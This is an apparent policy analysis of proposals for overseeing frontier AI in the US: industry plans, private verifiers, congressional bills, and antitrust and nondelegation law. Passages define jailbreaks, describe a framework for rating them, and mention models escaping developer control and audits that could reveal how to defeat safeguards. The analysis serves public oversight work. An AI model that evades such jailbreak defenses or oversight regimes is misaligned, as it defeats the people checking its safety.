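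This reply is only a partial defense of a private AI regulator. Duncan expressly left open whether FINRA is constitutional, and noted that the older cases upholding it had not dealt with a nondelegation challenge to its enforcement powers. The Amtrak test also makes good supervision harder. Having officials choose the board is one way to show that the agency is in charge, but it may also make the body part of the government, which would then need properly appointed officers.

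A better reply is to give the private body no role in enforcement. If it designs tests for AI models and recommends rules, while an agency makes the decisions and imposes the penalties, it has little executive power for either doctrine to restrict. But the agency would then need investigators who understand the technology, and a shortage of such people is much of the reason for wanting a private body.

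### Trump v. Slaughter and the case for a private board

In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, although the law allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal 6–3 on 29 June 2026. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC members from dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains that the ruling's principle covers the heads of any agency that exercises executive power.

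Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices do not carry executive power, and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). It would be hard to argue that an agency that could block the release of an AI model also lacks executive power.

Congress can therefore no longer protect the members of an AI commission with that kind of power from dismissal by the President. This makes a private board like the one Gadinis proposes more attractive, because its members would hold no federal office and the President couldn't fire them.

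The private nondelegation doctrine requires supervision by an agency, which the President now controls. Closer supervision makes the scheme safer in court but also makes it easier for the White House to steer the result. Having officials appoint the board doesn't solve this. The SEC appoints the board that oversees company auditors, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated that board as part of the government and struck down its members' protection from removal.

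A private board can still give independent advice. The health department replaced everyone on its committee on health data standards. A president could not do that to a private board, but could have the agency reject its recommendations.

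## The standards body that AI developers proposed in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight of frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a private regulator in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draw up a similar plan inside the Trump administration. By late September OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning to start their own standards body, which no agency would supervise.

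| Plan | Who pays | Who sits on it | What it sets or tests | Who can overrule it | Designated body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (June): a stronger CAISI | Taxpayers | Government staff | Tests models before release, certifies private assessors | Developers can decline its advice | No, a public agency set up by statute |
| Google (June): Frontier AI Regulatory Organization | Industry | Independent directors and industry representatives | Safety standards and audits | A federal agency, by veto | Yes |
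| Hassabis (July) | Mostly industry | Independent technical experts | Tests models before release | The federal government, as overseer | Yes, if a statute backs it |
| Bessent (July) | Undecided | Undecided, with roles for AI and finance companies | Safety standards | The SEC, to an unclear extent | Yes, if a statute backs it |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (September) | Not announced | Not announced | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | No public authority | No |

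### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has no permanent basis in statute. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asks Congress to give it one, along with more money and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model. The developer would make the final decision, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

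A duty to respond in public can be effective, because a company that ignored a warning would have trouble defending itself after an accident. Under the plan, though, the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computers. This rule protects companies from an agency that never finishes its work, but it also means a company could escape scrutiny by lobbying for a smaller CAISI budget. Congress could close this gap by letting CAISI extend the deadline once for a model that had shown dangerous abilities in early tests.

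Private organisations would still have a role. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine areas such as security and the use of AI to speed up AI research. CAISI would write the methods that these assessors use. Company auditors similarly check accounts against standards that somebody else sets.

In return, OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Companies would then have one set of rules to follow. But a weak federal law would displace any stronger state law.

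### Google's Frontier AI Regulatory Organization

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a private Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). It would maintain standards for building, testing and releasing frontier models, particularly for risks from cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a substantially new model, a company would have to attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and tested the model properly.

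Google names the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors but does not choose among them. This is a large omission because a veto is useful only to an agency that can tell a good technical standard from a bad one. The paper also does not say whether the agency could change a standard itself. Without that power, the arrangement would have the same weakness as the electricity grid's, under which FERC had to ask twice for clearer wording on frozen power plants.

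The paper's precedents include FINRA, NERC and the American Medical Association. Google describes them all as bodies that write and enforce binding rules, subject to an agency's veto. That description fits FINRA but not the medical association, which doctors need not join and whose fee committee only advises Medicare.

Google proposed introducing audits in two stages. At first, established audit firms would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could easily pass this *procedural* audit. Later, when the FARO had adopted technical standards, the government could require *substantive* audits of the models against them. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, introduced the paper on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). He called the audits "voluntary", which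 made the plan sound milder than the comparison with FINRA suggests.

The paper also sets three conditions for the audits:

- auditors would work from a standard, predefined set of documents, such as the model cards that describe a model's abilities and limits;
- companies could address the findings before the auditor completed the report;
- the final report would go to the FARO in confidence.

Some secrecy is necessary, since a report might describe how to steal a model or defeat its safeguards. But an auditor who sees only an agreed set of documents will struggle to discover what a company left out. Complete confidentiality would also prevent outside checks like the one that exposed the missing odd eighths on Nasdaq, because that check depended on public prices. Publishing a summary without the dangerous details would be a better compromise.

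Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google accepts the threshold in existing laws, 10²⁶ calculations during training, as a starting point but considers computing power a poor guide to risk. It wants either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government body that houses CAISI, to replace the threshold with a test of what a model can do. Congress should give that job to NIST, because otherwise a board that includes some developers would decide which of their competitors had to join.

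### Hassabis, Bessent and the stalled order

In mid-July, Hassabis published his own plan on X for a US body that would test the most powerful systems before their public release. Funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry," he wrote, because the body would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

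A board of independent technical experts would review the models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Government agencies and national laboratories would help design the tests for cyber and biological threats. These membership rules are stricter than those in Google's white paper, which gives industry representatives seats on the board. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the plan.

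The companies wanted a regulator that summer partly because a private body with published tests would at least tell them in advance what their models had to pass. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable its two best models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

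Bessent's plan became public a few days after Hassabis's. People familiar with it told Bloomberg (in a report carried by Claims Journal) that it would create an independent regulator that reports to the SEC, as FINRA does. The plan would give both Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

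Including the banks is a good idea. They have a commercial interest in strict tests because they are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking, and they have the money to send experts. Few other groups could argue with the developers on equal terms. But banks have no special reason to worry about biological weapons, and a board drawn from banks and AI developers would still need public members.

The SEC is a harder choice to defend. It has supervised private regulators for decades, but only in finance, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a listed company at the time. Its existing powers over brokers and share issues would not obviously let it stop the release of an AI model. An executive order could not give it that power, because a president can direct agencies to use their existing powers but cannot grant new ones. A private regulator with binding authority over developers would almost certainly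 need an act of Congress.

The White House drafted an order on a public-private body, but the order stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it failed to win enough support within the administration. A Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations may be right, since the executives' objections could have made officials lose interest. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

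### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

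The authority would set standards for outside testing before a model's release, for reporting safety incidents and for qualifying independent auditors. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement those resources, according to 李. Nobody had settled how the two organisations would divide the work.

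The group had discussed several people for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology advisers, Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The group had not yet formally approached all of them.

Barnes and Christiano would bring expertise that few public bodies can match. Christiano would also have a conflict of interest, because he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. If he took the post, he would advise a standards body on a company he helps to oversee, while advising the government on the same company's models. So few people are qualified that conflicts like this will be common, and the authority would need rules on when an adviser must stand aside.

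As of the late-September reports, the founders had not announced the authority's membership rules or how it would enforce its standards. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably stay outside the first round of assessments. They would avoid some costs but could have no say in standards that customers or legislators later expected them to meet.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepted the need for AI guardrails but questioned who was writing the rules and whom they would benefit. Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere competes with the three founders, but competitors are often the first to notice when a standard serves the people who wrote it.

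Without a law, the authority could not make any company join or pay. A founding company that disliked a ruling could leave and withdraw its funding. The accounting standards board had the same problem until Congress replaced donations with a compulsory levy.

### The Joint Commitment and the Frontier Model Forum

At the end of September the administration chose a different voluntary arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed after a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to adopt safety controls, monitor them internally, hire independent auditors and have their boards review the results. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*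 (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. For now it has no legal force.

The proposal has the support of Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed new oversight. Winning their support is an achievement, although they presumably agreed to a promise more readily than they would have agreed to a regulator.

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

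- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will check. The Standards Authority, which plans to set qualifications for auditors, may not exist yet when the companies hire them. The auditors have no deadline for completing their work.

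In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman, called the audit provision a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article acknowledges, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work. Her question is still a good one, because under the accord each company picks and pays its own auditor, as listed companies did before Congress created the audit board.

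Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute was more positive about the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

The guidance behind such audits may come from another industry group. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, identifies good safety practices and supports the development of standards. It is reportedly forming a technical committee to write guidance that would affect how people interpret its members' audits. No law gives the Forum this role. If auditors and officials adopt its guidance because they have nothing better, the audited companies will have helped decide what counts as a good result.

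The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, published in November, gives an idea of what such guidance can contribute. It describes a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. A *jailbreak* is a repeatable way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The scale combines scores for how much ability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

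This is useful work, and the developers are well placed to do it because they see many attacks on their own models. A common scale would let a company repair the most dangerous faults first and let officials compare companies' reports. The Forum also plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

But a scale also determines which failures look serious. If it gives too little weight to jailbreaks that are hard to discover, for example, a company could report only minor problems while a capable foreign intelligence service exploited a major one. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December and will consult its members when reviewing them. It would be better if outsiders reviewed them too, and if the Forum published its reasons for rejecting any major objection.

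### ASME v. Hydrolevel and the risk of antitrust suits

Rivals who write standards together also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Supreme Court held in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) that the standards body itself can be liable, even when a few volunteers misuse its name to benefit their employers.

The society, ASME, is a non-profit that publishes a safety code for boilers. By the time of the case, 46 states had adopted the code, which required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the 1960s a small competitor, Hydrolevel, began to sell one that included a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union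 Gas.

John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met its chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. Events then unfolded as follows:

1. James helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy the code. Hardin suggested changes, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.
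2. An ASME official passed the letter to Hardin, as chairman of the subcommittee. ASME's procedures let him answer it without consulting the other members, provided the reply was unofficial.
3. Hardin wrote that a delay would leave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. ASME sent out his answer on its own stationery.
4. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the letter to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

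Hydrolevel learned of the letter in 1972 and asked for a correction. By then James had become chairman of the subcommittee. He stayed out of its discussion of the complaint but helped write part of the reply. ASME now said that the code did not prohibit time delays as such, but customers remained wary.

Hydrolevel sued ASME and the two men's employers. The employers settled, but ASME fought the case to the Supreme Court, arguing that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court ruled against ASME six to three, because Hardin and James had acted with its apparent authority. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuses, and that the threat of damages would encourage it to do so.

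An association can also break the law through an open vote. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies wanted to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost 394 to 390, and the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against the largest steel conduit maker.

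The Standards Authority could face similar disputes. Suppose it required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. OpenAI could comply by switching off its servers, but a company could not withdraw a model that people had already downloaded. The requirement might be a sensible precaution and also remove cheaper competitors. A court would have to weigh the safety benefit against the loss of competition, and emails between the founders about their rivals would be important evidence. An agreement to delay new models would be even riskier, because it would restrict what the companies sell as well as how they test it.

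Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a standards body that loses an antitrust case generally owes only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if it has notified the government of its work and followed procedures like those in OMB's five tests. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part. A committee of three developers would probably not be balanced enough to qualify.

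A statute that provides for close government supervision could further protect developers from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court dismissed an antitrust challenge to fixed brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC direct power over them. OpenAI appears to recognise the antitrust problem, since its blueprint asks policymakers for "legal certainty" that would let developers share information and methods on safety. Congress could reasonably exempt safety tests and incident reports, but the exemption should not cover prices, customers or agreements about who may enter the market.

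### Who could hire the experts

The main argument for a private body is that it could hire AI experts more easily than a federal agency could. Google says a FARO could pay market salaries to attract people with serious expertise in AI, and that its employees could hold security clearances. FINRA pays market rates for the same reason. A federal agency on ordinary government pay would struggle to compete with companies that want the same few researchers.

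Congress is partly responsible for CAISI's difficulty in recruiting. OpenAI's blueprint proposes giving CAISI special hiring powers like those of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories, so that it could recruit quickly and offer competitive pay. Researchers could also serve in government temporarily. They might still favour a former or future employer, so CAISI would need to limit their work on that company's models.

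Britain's experience also counts against the claim that governments cannot do the work. The country's AI Security Institute, a public body, has tested frontier models for three years. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, sets out the safety practices it considers most urgent and offers to develop them with industry. The institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. A government can therefore employ people who understand the models, though Britain has not yet asked them to regulate.

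The Cato Institute objects to putting every task in one private organisation, because a body that powerful would attract the close supervision that slows self-regulation. It proposes that Congress charter several smaller evaluation bodies instead. One for cyber risks could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks could answer to the health department. CAISI would set the minimum tests and decide which models they cover, and the government would keep the power to punish a company or stop a release.

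This would put each private body under officials who already know something about the relevant danger, and would let the government compare evaluators and notice when one was too lenient. But some risks belong to no existing agency. A model that escapes its developer's control is neither a biological nor, strictly, a cybersecurity problem, so Cato's plan would have to leave it to CAISI or create another body. Several organisations would also compete for the same few experts. Cato warns that developers might seek out the most lenient evaluator, which makes its common minimum the most important part of the plan.

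## Bills in Congress: who advises, who checks and who decides

American law already provides for an adviser on AI. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the Commerce Secretary to set up a National AI Advisory Committee, with members from universities, companies, non-profits and federal laboratories, to advise the President and the White House office that coordinates AI policy. The Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members in April 2022, including professors, civil society leaders and executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In their first report, in May 2023, they urged wider use of the government's voluntary guidelines on managing AI risks.

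The committee is a government panel, so it isn't a designated body, and its remit covers AI policy in general. Because Congress required it, an agency head cannot abolish it, but officials could leave it idle, as they did with NCVHS.

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, which originated in an executive order by President Biden, had less protection. In April 2024 the department named 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The board helped produce guidance on AI in critical infrastructure that November. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, which ended the board after nine months.

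### The bills on the table

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

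The fourth text is a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, wrote it with a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They had published an outline in November and asked experts for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

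*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three newer texts, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who examines developers | Who can stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Private verifiers, hired by the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Overrides state laws on the same risks |
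| FRONTIER, revised | Private verifiers | The government | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR | Private verifiers | The government, which must approve a model before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The July bill names no private adviser or standards body. Its only advisory clause concerns expert panels, which would help the regulator decide who may work as a verifier. Hashim and colleagues mention no advisory or standards body in the other three texts.

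The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. No private organisation would have a right to be consulted first. But the bill would also require developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". An industry group such as the planned Standards Authority could therefore shape what companies do without being named in the law, if enough of them adopted its guidance.

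### How a verifier would work under the July bill

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private assessor that the government licenses to check a developer's safety measures. Only "very large" developers would have to hire one. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of such spending would need only a yearly audit.

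The audit asks whether a company followed its own safety framework. The IVO also has to judge whether the framework is good enough. The process has six main steps:

1. **Rules.** The Under Secretary has 180 days from enactment to issue regulations on licences, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an assessment.
2. **Licence.** An applicant submits a plan that covers its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.
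3. **Assessment.** The developer hires an IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessment covers models that the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.
4. **Report.** At least every six months, the IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
5. **Response.** The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has another seven to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
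6. **Revocation.** The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or uses obsolete methods. The same applies if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

Sending the report to the company and the government at the same time is a good rule, because the company can't negotiate over the wording before the government sees it. Google's plan doesn't include this rule.

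If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it.

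The IVO cannot fine a company or stop a release. If a developer refuses to hand over records, the U.S. Attorney General or the attorney general of a state that has opted in can sue. This division of work makes the scheme safer under the private nondelegation doctrine than the horse racing law.

When a problem is serious but not yet imminent, the developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations, but later regulations will determine when it must fix the problem. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early.

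### A verifier is not an adviser

A lenient IVO lets the one company it judges get away with weak safeguards, but an adviser helps write the rule for every company, so a biased one can lower the standard for the whole industry, as NASD's market makers could have done through its committees. A good verifier also can't fix a bad rule. When FASB's standards let companies leave out the cost of stock options, even an honest auditor had to accept accounts that did so.

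The July bill blurs this distinction because its standard is so general. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring benefits worth $20 billion and estimates a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion of damage. On the simplest reading, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and it fails.

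Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 3% chance, so many results would depend on the verifier's methods and assumptions, and two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about similar models. How much risk the public should bear in return for a useful product is also a political question. The Under Secretary would have some control over the answer by approving each IVO's plan and setting minimum requirements. But Congress would do better to have the agency set the acceptable level of risk itself and let verifiers check whether a company meets it.

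Fathom considers the flexibility a strength. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that fixed rules won't work because AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. Competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress or an agency. This is an advantage, given that NERC's voters took years to agree on standards for winter weather and inverters. But developers choose which verifier assesses them, and they may prefer one that asks fewer questions.

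### Who pays the verifier

The July bill requires the developer to "retain" an IVO but does not specify who pays, though presumably the developer does. For the yearly audits, the bill forbids payment that depends on the results and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The section on IVOs has no matching rules and leaves conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding to the Under Secretary's regulations.

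A ban on payment by results would help, but an IVO would still want its client to renew the contract. The market would be so small that losing one client could matter a great deal. If five developers qualified, an IVO that served two of them for equal fees would lose half its income when either left. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one that dislikes its findings.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. This would address the conflict of interest more directly than disclosure, because evaluators would no longer depend on one company's goodwill, much as FASB is funded by a levy.

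The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The practical reason is that few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. But this protection leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main penalty for careless work. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years before anyone noticed.

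The Under Secretary could look for such mistakes earlier by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The licensing test in the July bill covers only ties to the AI industry. Disclosing all major funders would let officials consider both kinds of influence, and would be fairer than excluding people for their views in a field with so few experts.

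### An office created in a definition

One criticism of the July bill is that it barely sets up the office it depends on. A line in the definitions requires the Commerce Secretary to appoint the Under Secretary. The bill doesn't require Senate confirmation, although the law does for the department's other under secretaries, and it provides no budget or special hiring powers. Developers would pay a fee, but it would cover only the cost of registering them.

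The sponsors' June discussion draft relied on CAISI and included it in the opening subtitle, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The July bill does not mention CAISI.

The sponsors improved the bill in other ways after seven weeks of comments. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because it overrode too many state laws. It supported the July version, which left states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to *ICYMI* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

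The new office would have 180 days to finish three sets of regulations and build a confidential system for incident reports. HHS missed a longer deadline for its first health data standards. An office that started without staff would probably miss its deadlines or borrow heavily from the working methods of developers and would-be verifiers.

It would also have trouble evaluating those methods. To license an IVO, the Under Secretary must judge whether its tests for biological weapons or loss of control are adequate, and an official without specialists would have to trust the applicant or the expert panels. The bill doesn't say who would sit on the panels or how to handle their conflicts of interest. Because a government official would set up the panels, FACA's rules on balance and openness would normally apply. The panels would advise only on licences, while the EU's scientific panel can warn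 regulators about a particular model.

Revoking a licence would be difficult too. If there were only two or three IVOs, closing one could leave a developer without a verifier, because the others might already have too much work. The office would then have a reason to tolerate a poor IVO. Private verifiers can do much of an agency's detailed work, but the agency needs enough experts of its own to catch their mistakes and to manage if a verifier loses its licence.

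### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE draft would give the detailed work to public employees. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous one.

A developer could not choose these evaluators or threaten to replace them with a cheaper firm. The evaluators would also learn how the company works, which could help the agency write better rules for all developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan, argues that with only about five laboratories to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than private assessment.

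That argument is persuasive if the government can hire enough people. Evaluators who spend every day at one company may also come to see its problems as the company does, or hope for a job there. The agency could reduce this risk by moving them between companies and limiting how soon they can work for one they have assessed.

Independence from the White House is a separate problem. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president who wanted a favoured company's model released could put pressure on government evaluators more easily than on private ones. An IVO would have some protection because the President could not dismiss its staff, but an official under the President's control would decide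 whether it kept its licence.

Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Such limits would need excellent technical advice, because a badly chosen measure could hold back harmless work or miss dangerous work. They would also give developers a stronger reason to influence that advice.

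Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, though the Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act would not be much faster on assessments, since it allows six months for the licensing rules and then up to a year from the first suitable licence before an existing developer must hire an IVO.

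MONITOR has the strictest control over releases because developers would need approval for each advanced model, but it relies on IVOs for the assessments. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said the law should require them everywhere (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Under a licensing scheme, a late or mistaken assessment could keep a safe model off the market, so the choice of verifier would matter more to developers than under FRONTIER.

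### Illinois's audit law

While Congress debated, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. Illinois's law, SB 315, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

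The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act aimed its clause on state laws partly at SB 315. In exchange, large developers would have faced a federal audit within a year of enactment, possibly before the first Illinois audit. The three newer texts would let Illinois keep any stronger requirements. The same company could then face two audits, but Illinois could still check developers if the federal office was late or short of staff.

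## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The older bodies have long records, but the bills in Congress describe verifiers that do not exist yet, so nobody knows how well they would work.

| | HIPAA's advisers | Medicare's fee committee (RUC) | FINRA | FASB | NERC | EU standards committee (JTC 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A 1996 law names them | Medicare's choice | SEC registration under a 1938 law | SEC recognition under a 2002 law | FERC certification under a 2005 law | A Commission request |
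| Who votes | Members of the standards organisations | Mostly doctors from specialty societies | A board with 11 public members, ten from industry and the chief executive | Seven full-time members with no other employer | Ten segments of companies, customers and public bodies, then independent trustees | National standards bodies |
| Who pays | Members and volunteers; taxpayers for NCVHS | The AMA and specialty societies | Brokers, through compulsory fees | Listed companies, through a compulsory levy | Electricity users, through compulsory charges | Participants and their employers, with some EU grants |
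| What the agency must do with the advice | Normally adopt a private standard and "rely on" NCVHS, with no deadline for a reply | Nothing specific | Decide within 240 days, or the rule counts as approved | Nothing; standards bind unless the SEC objects | Give "due weight" to NERC's expertise, then approve or remand | Check the standard against the law before citing it |
| Can the agency write its own rule? | Yes, with difficulty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but it can order one | Yes |
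| Time from need to binding rule | Almost 32 years (claims attachments) | Yearly, though old values can last for years | 20 months (day trading) | 20 years (stock options) | 12 years (winter standards) | Over three years to the first standard |
| Main recorded failure | Decades without an attachment standard | Higher prices for specialties close to the committee | NASD ignored dealers' wide spreads | Retreat on stock options in 1994 | No binding winter rule before the 2021 blackout | Missed deadlines that helped to postpone legal duties |

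The EU's advisory forum and scientific panel are not in the table because they don't draft rules.

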